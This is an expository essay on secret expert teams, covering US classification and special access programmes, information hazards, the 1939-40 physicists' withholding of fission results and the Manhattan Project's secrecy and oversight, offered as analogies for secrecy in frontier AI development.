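# Secret expert teams as a response to dangerous technology, and the costs of secrecy in AI security

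## What a secret expert team is and how to judge one

A secret expert team is a small group of specialists who work on a threat and keep their existence, membership, methods or findings from the public. Governments have used such teams to build weapons, break ciphers and hunt for nuclear devices. Scientists and companies have also formed them without government orders. All of these teams raise the question of whether a few experts should quietly handle a technology that threatens everyone. Physicists faced that question over nuclear fission in 1939, and people now ask it about artificial intelligence (AI). The answer depends a good deal on what the experts hide and from whom.

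### Secret, covert, classified, compartmented

"Secret" is a broad word for information that someone withholds, whether or not a law is involved. A few scientists who agree not to publish a result have a secret, and so does a company with an unreleased product.

"Covert" has a narrower meaning than "secret". *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), a guide for the US Congress, distinguishes covert operations, which conceal the sponsor, from clandestine ones, which conceal the activity. When the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) orchestrated the overthrow of Iran's government in 1953, anyone in Tehran could see that the government had fallen, but the American role was hidden. US law also limits covert action to attempts to influence conditions abroad, so a team that quietly repairs something dangerous at home is secret but not covert.

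"Classified" is a legal status. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), the executive order on which the Pentagon based its 2024 rules for its most restricted programmes, allows an authorised official to classify information only if the US government owns, produces or controls it. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons, cryptology or the vulnerabilities of systems, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The order has three levels: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To read classified material, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", which means that their task must require access, whatever their rank. People who break the rules risk criminal penalties.

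A company's unreleased AI model is therefore not classified merely because the company guards it well. Unless the government has some claim on the information, employment contracts, locked doors and trade-secret law protect it.

In a "compartmented" project, managers divide the work so that even people with security clearances see only the part they need. An engineer may hold a Top Secret clearance and still not know what the next office is doing.

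### Special access programmes

The strongest form of this in US law is the special access programme, a set of security rules stricter than the normal ones for information at the same classification level. Only a few senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General, may create one, unless the president authorises someone else. They may do so only if a statute requires the programme, or if they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it. The Pentagon sorts its programmes into "umbrellas", which contain compartments and sub-compartments. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) requires managers to limit access to the minimum number of people necessary.

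These programmes differ in how much their managers may admit. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2013), a research and advocacy group, officials may publicly confirm that an "acknowledged" programme exists, but the existence of an "unacknowledged" one is classified. "Waived" programmes are more sensitive still, and differ in what Congress is told about them.

The U.S. Code's statute on congressional oversight, *Special access programs*, requires the Secretary of Defense to report every year on each programme's purpose, milestones and cost. No programme may begin until thirty days after the defence committees are notified. The Secretary may, case by case, leave information out of the reports on national security grounds, but must then give it, with the reason for the waiver, to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. The Federation counted eight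 legislators who may learn of a waived programme. A U.S. Air Force (2017) policy directive has a longer list that includes the leaders of the intelligence committees and the committees' staff directors. On either count, most of the members who vote on the defence budget do not know what the programme is.

Congress has pushed back a little. Since 2021, a clause in a neighbouring statute, the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, has forbidden the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from taking any action that would limit the defence committees' access to classified programmes. But under the Pentagon's 2024 policy, a contractor's employee still may not give programme material to a member of Congress without approval from the office that runs the system.

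There is some evidence that secrecy this strict has bad results. The Federation cited the A-12, a naval aircraft that the Pentagon abandoned after spending billions of dollars, and Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket meant for missile defence. Both led to audits by an inspector general. In 1991 the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the special access system was harming the national security it was supposed to serve. Two troubled projects do not show that secrecy caused the trouble, since open weapons projects fail too, but the committee had seen more of the programmes than any outside critic could.

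### Four things a team can hide

A team can hide its existence, members, methods or findings, in nearly any combination, and which of these it hides matters more than whether it is called secret.

Hiding a team's existence is the most drastic choice, because nobody can question a team they have never heard of. Under the 2009 order, an agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that it has a record when the record's existence is itself classified. Hiding only the members' identities is less drastic, because a legislature can still summon the team's head, but outsiders cannot check whether the staff are competent or have a stake in the outcome.

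Teams that hide their methods usually do so to stop an opponent from working around them. The public may then see a result but be unable to judge how sound it is. A team's rules are part of its methods, but a government can publish the rules without revealing any operation. In 2013 the Pentagon kept its special access programmes secret but released its instruction on managing them, which replaced a 1997 version that officials had considered too sensitive to publish.

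Findings are the hardest of the four. A finding may be dangerous in anyone's hands, or other people may need it to protect themselves, and often both are true. If an engineer finds a security hole in a common program, keeping it secret hides it from attackers but also from everyone who runs the program.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its usual name in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside false information, though it can also do plenty of damage.

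Several of his distinctions bear on secret teams. A "data hazard" comes from specifics, such as a weapon's blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea, even without specifics. The thought of using fission to make a bomb may be enough for a capable group to work out the rest. Demonstrating that something is possible also gives rivals useful information, even if they learn nothing else. An "attention hazard" can arise from facts already in print. Someone looking for a way to do harm has a huge number of possibilities to search, and experts shorten that search when they publicly single out the worst vulnerability. Knowledge can also endanger the person who has it by making them a target, which is one reason to keep a team's members anonymous.

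If the idea alone is dangerous, keeping the blueprints secret achieves little. A clumsy attempt at concealment can also create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden thing is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Bostrom catalogued harms without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of open information, and he wrote that anyone drawing policy from the catalogue would have to do that first. Showing that a piece of knowledge is an information hazard therefore gives a reason to consider secrecy, but not enough reason to adopt it.

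### The claims for secrecy and against it

The case for a secret team rests mostly on four claims. The first is that an adversary who knows the plan will adapt to it. Camouflage fails once the enemy has a map of what it hides, and a broken cipher stops being useful once the enemy knows it is broken. The second is that dangerous knowledge spreads and cannot be recalled. The third is that publicity may start a race, as rivals hurry to get what they have just learned is possible, or cause a panic that does more damage than the threat. The fourth is that a small group can decide quickly because it doesn't have to wait for a public argument to end. But secrecy can also slow a response, since compartments can keep information from people who need it urgently. The 2009 order allows an agency head to disclose classified information to uncleared people when there is an imminent threat to life, which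 would be unnecessary if the people who needed the information always had it.

But a team that consults few people has few people to find its mistakes. Dividing the work into compartments makes this worse, because a specialist who sees only one part of a design cannot notice that it clashes with another. A commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Representative Larry Combest in the 1990s made the most substantial official statement of this worry. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* described secrecy as a form of government regulation, unusual in that the public cannot know its extent or content. In the commission's view, too much secrecy leaves policymakers poorly informed, government unaccountable and citizens unable to debate.

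A further objection is that nobody outside the team can stop a bad decision, since an overseer who depends on the team for information can act only on what the team chooses to share. The history of US intelligence gives this objection some support. According to DeVine, when President Eisenhower approved the Iranian operation, Congress had no dedicated system for overseeing intelligence and no law required him to tell Congress. Congress passed its first law on notification of covert action in 1974 and set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977. Even then, President Carter did not inform Congress before the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, because he feared for the security of the operation. The Reagan administration did not tell Congress about its scheme to fund the Contra rebels in Nicaragua with money from arms sales to Iran. Congress tightened the rules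 after these episodes.

Critics also point out that secrets kept from citizens may still reach rivals, because foreign governments employ spies. The chance of a leak also rises with the number of people who know. Government Executive's *Panel* (1997) reported the commission's finding that leaks of classified information had become "almost routine". Bostrom adds that if secrets leak faster the further ahead a country gets, a country that races ahead in secret may gain no lasting lead and only speed up both sides' progress towards worse weapons. He suggests that rushing to invent a fission bomb long before any enemy could have had one might be an example.

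The remaining objection is that secrecy concentrates power in the hands of those who know the secret. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo includes this objection in his case against building very advanced AI in secret.

The commission called some secrecy vital for saving lives and for effective diplomacy, but it argued that officials would protect real secrets better if they had fewer of them. It complained that federal secrets at the time were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret." I find no serious author on either side who wants everything open or everything secret. They disagree about where the burden of proof lies.

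### Four terms from AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as human experts at all, or nearly all, cognitive work. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and to be able to tell whether it does. Secrecy matters here because developers who can't tell whether their system pursues those aims may need outsiders to examine it.

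Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before releasing it publicly, or without ever doing so. Staff might use the model to write code or run experiments for months while nobody outside the company knows how capable it is. A company can therefore have something like a secret programme without deciding to start one.

The US government is also starting to apply formal classification to AI work. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, commits the president to working with private companies on AI security. Its section on frontier models requires several agencies to develop a classified process for assessing advanced cyber capabilities.

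### Four questions for every case

Wartime physicists, codebreakers, software engineers and AI companies have little in common on the surface, but the same four questions fit them all:

1. Did the team achieve its aim?
2. Did secrecy contribute to the result?
3. Who could have corrected or stopped the team?
4. What did the secrecy cost later?

We should judge a secret team by the aim it or its sponsors had at the start, because a team can outlive its first purpose and find another. It is much harder to establish whether secrecy contributed to a team's success. Secret teams often get excellent people, a great deal of money and a sense of emergency, any of which might explain the success. A fair test would compare the team with the same people and money working in the open, but nobody has ever run that experiment. We can instead look for a mechanism, some particular thing that an opponent would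 have done if they had known about the work.

Correction requires oversight, meaning that people outside the team can demand information and change or stop the work. A legislator who hears about a programme but has no power over it is not overseeing it in this sense. Later harms often fall on people who had no part in the decision, and they can appear decades after the emergency has ended.

The historical cases are only analogies. Building a nuclear weapon takes scarce material and large plants, whereas a trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy. Wartime governments could also command obedience that a company cannot. A case from the 1940s can show that a kind of failure is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely that failure is today.

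The record is also lopsided. Agencies hold the files on their own secret work and have a large say in when to open them. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, error or embarrassment, but outsiders cannot check whether officials have obeyed when the agency will not admit that a file exists. Some successes must be missing too, such as threats that a team removed before anyone heard of them. The two gaps probably do not cancel out, because officials have far more reason to publicise an old triumph than an old waste of money. By 2013 complaints about special access programmes had become rarer and the Pentagon ran them in a more orderly way, but the Federation of American Scientists wrote that it was "impossible to say" whether the programmes had also become more successful.

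## The physicists who withheld fission results, 1939 to 1940

A few physicists with no official authority were the first to try secrecy as a defence against nuclear weapons. Their leader, Leo Szilard, was a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the story from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the methods he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents.

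In January 1939 Szilard was unemployed in New York when he learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split the uranium nucleus in Germany.

### What a chain reaction needs

A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it, a process called fission. Fission releases energy, and in early 1939 some physicists suspected that it also released new neutrons. Those might split further nuclei, but some would escape from the material, and nuclei would absorb others without splitting. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another. A single fission leads to k^n fissions in the nth round. If k is 0.9, the reaction has almost died out after fifty rounds. If k is 1.1, there are more than a hundred fissions in the fiftieth round, and if k is 2, there are about a million billion.

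The value of k is the number of neutrons released per fission times the fraction that cause another fission. If each fission releases two neutrons, more than half of them must cause another fission for the reaction to grow. If each releases three and a half, about 29 per cent is enough. Any physicist could therefore use a published figure for neutrons per fission to judge whether a chain reaction was worth pursuing, and whether to warn a government about it. The true figure is about 2.5. Few laboratories could measure it, because experimenters had to distinguish a few new neutrons from the many they had fired at the uranium.

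### The appeal to Paris

Szilard first tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Szilard recalled in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if you may die of it.

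On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was the most likely to try the same experiment. His appeal was tentative. He mentioned the danger of bombs but called his letter "merely a precaution", and promised to cable if American physicists agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

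Szilard had meanwhile found the same thing. He borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon. Fermi's team confirmed the result by a different method. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted that the majority was against him and arranged for the journal to delay the papers.

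When news of the French article arrived, Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Hans Halban, one of Joliot's collaborators. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts.

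The plan won surprisingly wide support. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support from Britain, and the organizers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to go along. Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, although he doubted that the secret could be kept. A rival group in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined too.

Joliot's group answered around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard replied that this work concerned a harmless side effect, the few neutrons that emerge seconds after fission. In his final cable, Joliot said he favoured publishing now. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, which appeared on 22 April. In a *Memorandum* (1939) dated the next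 day, Szilard put the number at "about two". The French team's estimate was too high, and so made a chain reaction look easier than it is.

### The laboratory that declined

Joliot had several reasons, as his colleagues later recalled. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he thought a bomb was many years away while nuclear power might come soon. If another group published first, his team might lose the money it needed to work on nuclear power. The French also found it hard to believe in an unprecedented pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They doubted that manuscripts could circulate through four countries without reaching Germany or the Soviet Union.

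On 19 April Joliot wrote to Szilard that he supported an agreement in principle, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. His condition was reasonable, because any such pact fails if even one person who can make the discovery publishes it. That person need not be reckless, because if he expects someone else to publish anyway, he would lose the credit by staying silent and protect nobody.

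Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that the prospect of a fission bomb was common knowledge in 1939, which supports Joliot's view that it was too late for secrecy. But a general prospect is less useful than a measurement. The French wrongly believed that scientists everywhere were hunting for the new neutrons. According to Weart, only the Columbia physicists were running a similar experiment. The news report that troubled the French also wrongly treated the Washington group's delayed neutrons as the same discovery.

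Szilard thought the Americans could have persuaded Joliot to withhold his results by withholding their own, because they would have seen his work while he could not see theirs, but nobody tested this. After some weeks, George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided that everything should be published. Szilard later learned that Pegram had relied partly on a mistake. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois knew the Columbia results and inferred that they had spread, but Szilard had told Goldhaber himself, under a promise of secrecy. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department history, attributes the collapse of the secrecy effort largely to Joliot's refusal, but the Americans' poor knowledge of who had been told in confidence also contributed.

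The French estimate led to action in Britain and Germany within weeks. George Thomson decided to warn the British government and begin experiments with uranium. Georg Joos wrote to the German education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office. Weart concludes that publication set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

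### The graphite measurement

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to do something about secrecy. The only suggestion he got came in April 1940, when an admiral attending as an observer said the scientists might censor themselves.

He had already begun with his own work. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, and asked the journal to delay printing it. He and Albert Einstein then let the White House know that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up. This threat helped bring about another meeting of the committee.

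The reactor needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium's rare isotope U-235 much more readily than fast ones. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap and plentiful, but it would work only if it absorbed almost no neutrons. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured the absorption and found it extremely small.

Szilard suggested that Fermi keep the figure to himself. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But Pegram, who had changed his mind since the previous year, asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied.

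Later in 1940 German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed a substantial number of neutrons. They gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which contains deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen. They never got enough of it. The French had also committed to deuterium, the British followed the French, and Soviet physicists at first did not seriously consider carbon.

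This is the best evidence that the physicists' secrecy achieved something, because it identifies something specific that an opponent might have done differently. Weart still claims only that, had the figure appeared, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". A contradictory result from Fermi would have given the Germans a strong reason to measure again, so secrecy removed a likely chance to correct their error, although it did not cause it. Even with a working reactor, the Germans would have been a long way from a bomb, because they would still have had to recognise the value of plutonium, the new element that a reactor makes, and then produce enough of it. The silence over graphite probably made a German reactor less likely, but nobody can say how much it reduced the chance of a German bomb.

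### Breit's committee

In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper, partly by implying that an official scheme for withholding papers was under way, which was not yet true.

Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They had not seen any connection with fission. Scientists can withhold a dangerous result only if they know it is dangerous, and those who knew were keeping quiet. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

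By this time Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had found a better method, a committee to control publication. He proposed it as a member of a division of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. The Council set up a general committee for all fields of military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. In *Gregory Breit*, an interview (Breit and Weart 1975), he recalled naming the subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium.

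Editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who mailed them to his members and told the editors their decisions. The members let harmless papers through and showed sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks he had American fission research under complete control. The arrangement was voluntary throughout, and no government took part in it.

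No one outside physics checked the committee's decisions. Breit chose people he trusted, without official clearance, and left out Szilard because of prejudice against him. He had trouble over including Hans Bethe because somebody in a high position feared that Bethe was unreliable. But the committee could not punish anyone, so an author who thought it was wrong could have tried to publish anyway. This gave physicists a check on Breit that they would not have had on a government censor.

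### Why the second attempt held

The war is the obvious explanation for why physicists agreed to withhold their results. German troops were overrunning France as Breit wrote his letters. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

Breit's request was also easier to meet. Szilard had needed separate promises from laboratories in several countries, each of which had to trust rivals it could not watch, while Breit needed the cooperation of journal editors. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office, so an author who waited had little reason to fear that an American competitor would publish first. The promise of later credit helped too. Szilard had worried that silence was a heavy sacrifice for physicists who were not yet established, and had even suggested paying them. Breit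 could also write as a committee chairman of the National Research Council, an advantage Szilard and Weisskopf had lacked in their dealings with Paris.

Breit also had no one like Joliot to win over. The other leading countries had already stopped publishing because they were at war, so control of American journals stopped most of the remaining publication. All these conditions changed between the spring of 1939 and the summer of 1940, so the record cannot show which change was decisive. Breit's method would probably have worked poorly in 1939, because the French could still have published in *Nature*.

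The committee's apparent success was also partly due to war work. Smyth called the committee very successful, but he added that war work soon absorbed most American physicists and reduced the flow of papers almost to nothing.

### What Flerov noticed

Time magazine noticed the missing papers. It reported on the "voluntary censorship" and said the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice.

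In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. The Soviet Union suspended nuclear research after the German invasion in 1941, and Flerov tried without success to get colleagues and officials to restart it. He then noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. He inferred that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

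The review calls it unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference. According to a Wilson Center archive note on Kurchatov's appeal to Lavrenty Beria, Stalin started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prodded by his scientists and by intelligence reports on the Anglo-American work. Spies would probably have alerted him without Flerov. But Flerov was not the only one who took silence as a sign of secret work. The bookseller Ptak quotes, at third hand, the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin's view that the lack of any American response to the 1940 discovery helped to convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. Szilard had reasoned in the same way about Germany. In letters to Joliot drafted in April 1940, he cited reports that the Germans had stopped publishing on uranium and were working in secret.

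This case fits Bostrom's attention hazard, since the concealment itself suggested that there was something valuable to hide. Breit could have disguised the gap only by continuing to publish a plausible stream of nuclear papers, and hardly anyone was left to write them because the physicists were away on war work. But continued publication would also have informed the Soviets, and in more detail. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* had already urged military use of atomic energy in February 1941, citing recent research papers, most of them from abroad. Flerov could infer from the silence that a project existed, but not how well graphite worked or what Turner had predicted.

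### The price of silence

Secrecy caused one problem early on. When the uranium committee was planning a meeting in the spring of 1940, its chairman, Lyman Briggs, at first wanted to leave out Szilard and Fermi because the matter was secret, even though they had produced the results the committee was to discuss. They attended after Alexander Sachs, the economist who had carried Einstein's first letter to President Roosevelt, objected.

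The scientists whose papers were withheld lost less than Szilard had feared. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes letters from the spring of 1946 in which Tate prepared to print eighteen withheld items, including two reports on the discovery of plutonium that Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had submitted in early 1941. Richard Tolman, who had led the wartime project's declassification committee, advised Tate that an author had no legal obligation to consult anyone about publishing, but that doing so would be prudent. Many of the papers appeared that April, and Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

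The delay was harder on physicists outside the secret work, who went five years without the results. Physics Today (2012) describes a group at the University of Pennsylvania that began working out what the government had left out of Smyth's account in the autumn of 1945. In the introduction to the resulting book, their department chairman complained that free research in nuclear physics had "ceased abruptly in 1941".

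## The Manhattan Project

While Breit was holding back American papers on fission, physicists in Britain were working out in secret whether anyone could build a uranium bomb. Their answer helped launch the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. People who want a secret emergency programme against a new danger, including those who now call for one to build advanced AI, often take the project as their model. It grew out of the work of a few experts, but by 1944 it employed as many people as live in a fair-sized city.

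### The MAUD Committee

In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, argued that a small sphere of pure uranium-235 could explode with the force of thousands of tons of TNT. The British government set up a secret committee under George Thomson to investigate. The committee took its name, MAUD, from a puzzling mention of "Maud Ray" in a telegram from Niels Bohr. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the members learned only in 1943 that Maud Ray was a governess in Kent who had taught Bohr's son English.

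A lump of uranium-235 explodes only above a certain mass, called the critical mass. In a smaller lump, so many neutrons escape through the surface that each fission causes, on average, fewer than one further fission. Two such lumps can't explode while they are apart, so a bomb has to bring them together very fast.

The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb practicable. It estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant making three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The members admitted that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, because a lump below the critical mass does not explode. They also thought that their approach would occur to any capable physicist,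 and Germany had many capable physicists.

A draft went to Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American war research. According to the US Department of Energy, Bush asked a new National Academy of Sciences committee under Arthur Compton to study the critical mass and destructive power of a bomb, partly to verify the British results. Britain, fighting for survival, could not spare the resources for a full programme, so the Americans took the lead.

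MAUD shows that a small secret team can work well on a single question when a year or so of calculation and laboratory work can largely answer it and a separate group can check the reasoning. MAUD's members were much worse at predicting the industrial work that would follow, which cost the Americans about $2 billion and did not produce a bomb until July 1945.

### Half a million people

In March 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the programme and asked for "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to treat this as a mandate to hide even the existence of a secret project. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took command that autumn. Workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, and reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. Physicists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago worked on the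 chain reaction, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs.

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) cites a formerly secret personnel report showing that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Turnover was high, averaging 20 per cent a month among construction workers at Hanford. Wellerstein therefore estimates that about half a million people, or roughly one American in 250, worked on the bomb before August 1945. At most a couple of thousand of them worked at Los Alamos.

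Groves could not hide sites of this size from their neighbours, so he hid their purpose. Most of the workers did not know it and so could not reveal it. Steven Aftergood (2014) of the Federation of American Scientists reports that there were still more than 1,500 leak investigations during the project. Outsiders could also work out the secret for themselves. Seven Indian scientists touring the United States in early 1945 asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee, and alarmed security officers tried to find out who had told them about it. The scientists said they had deduced what was going on, as any technical person might.

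### Groves and Oppenheimer on compartmentation

Groves insisted on strict compartmentalization. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he was the only person who knew the entire project. Workers learned only what their tasks required and could discuss it only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

Groves had two arguments for limiting people to their own part of the work. A spy or a careless talker could give away only that part, and scientists would stay on task instead of pursuing interesting side questions. Stanley Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, adds that Groves saw the scientists' contribution as crucial but only one of many critical components. Groves was building huge factories in Tennessee and Washington State at the same time, so it was reasonable for him to think that most people did not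 need to know about the whole project.

The scientists replied that they could not solve hard problems in pieces. They were used to learning by talking frankly with colleagues, and someone who does not know what a part is for cannot suggest a better one. Szilard, by then at the Chicago laboratory, was among the most outspoken critics. According to OSTI, Groves thought him troublesome at best and an enemy agent at worst.

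J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, won better terms from Groves than Szilard had because he offered something in return. Groves had planned to run a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how Oppenheimer conceded tight controls between Los Alamos and the outside world while insisting on free communication within the laboratory. Guards watched the gates, censors read the mail, and residents could at first leave the area only in emergencies. Inside, under rules Oppenheimer had set by June 1943, anyone could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or maintain security more easily. Nobody regulated conversation, although Oppenheimer's staff urged people to think before speaking.

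Los Alamos also started a weekly colloquium on technical problems. Groves complained that people discussed too much of the overall project at it, and Oppenheimer answered that the meetings raised morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, even though the laboratory needed this information.

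The Department credits the colloquium with holding the laboratory together. It is harder to name a discovery that depended on it, since there was no second Los Alamos run on Groves's rules for comparison. Oak Ridge offers a partial one. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below* that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant and found workers handling uranium solution in a way that would become dangerous as the uranium grew purer. The army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much at once, but they did not know that water slows neutrons and so makes a far smaller amount dangerous. Oppenheimer then sent Feynman to explain the physics to the plant's engineers. Feynman liked a good story and told this one decades later, but it is plausible that people who did not know what they were making could not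 recognise the hazard.

### What Congress and Truman knew

The project's leaders worried about Congress as well as Germany. Wellerstein explains that Germany probably could not have stopped the project even if it had known about it, whereas members of Congress could have cut off the money or forced a public debate.

At first officials paid for the work with money Congress had approved for other purposes, but by 1944 this was no longer enough. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes how officials asked a handful of congressional leaders for $800 million and had them hide it in a military spending bill under the words "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for. One senator was invited to the secret briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where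 he was going. Edmondson found no real argument about the bill's contents in the floor debates.

Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who investigated waste at military sites, was harder to put off. In February 1945 he complained to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that he could not get information and had to rely on rumours. He had heard that the project involved "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the product would keep Berlin burning for a year. Engel thought this far-fetched, and he threatened to attack the budget in public.

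Robert Patterson (1945), Stimson's deputy, described in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* how he and Groves then met Engel and two colleagues. Patterson told them that this was the department's most secret and most important project, that it had the backing of the best scientists and companies, and that he himself did not know what it was. By then the government had spent $1.2 billion. Engel answered that he had a duty to ask what the money was buying. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being, and perhaps taking four especially discreet legislators to see the two main plants.

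Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge with a few colleagues. Groves wrote that they were so impressed they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson advises some caution about Groves's stories. Even a critic as stubborn as Engel could therefore check whether the army was overpaying for houses, but he had no way to judge whether the project should exist.

As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee on waste in war spending, which decided to inspect the Hanford site. The War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded him to drop his inquiry. When Truman became vice-president in January 1945, Roosevelt still chose not to tell him about the bomb, although he had told the previous vice-president, Henry Wallace. Smyth recorded that Wallace was in the small group that set policy on the bomb in 1941. When Roosevelt died in April, Stimson had to tell the new president that the weapon existed.

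Supervision within the government was also thin. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves recalled a superior who knew little more than that Groves had the job. When Groves's engineers could not make the barrier, the porous material that separated the uranium, the superior did not want to hear about it. This was convenient for Groves, but he thought nobody in that position should have allowed him to "go freewheeling".

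### Fuchs and Hall

Stalin knew about the project long before Truman did, and Soviet intelligence later had sources inside Los Alamos, including two scientists. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission, passed on detailed information about weapons design. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at the laboratory, supplied data on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium to a critical state with ordinary explosives. Neither man knew about the other, so Soviet scientists could check each man's reports against the other's.

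Project officials did not notice how much information spies were passing to the Soviet Union. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, according to which prompt action had kept spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, in August 1949.

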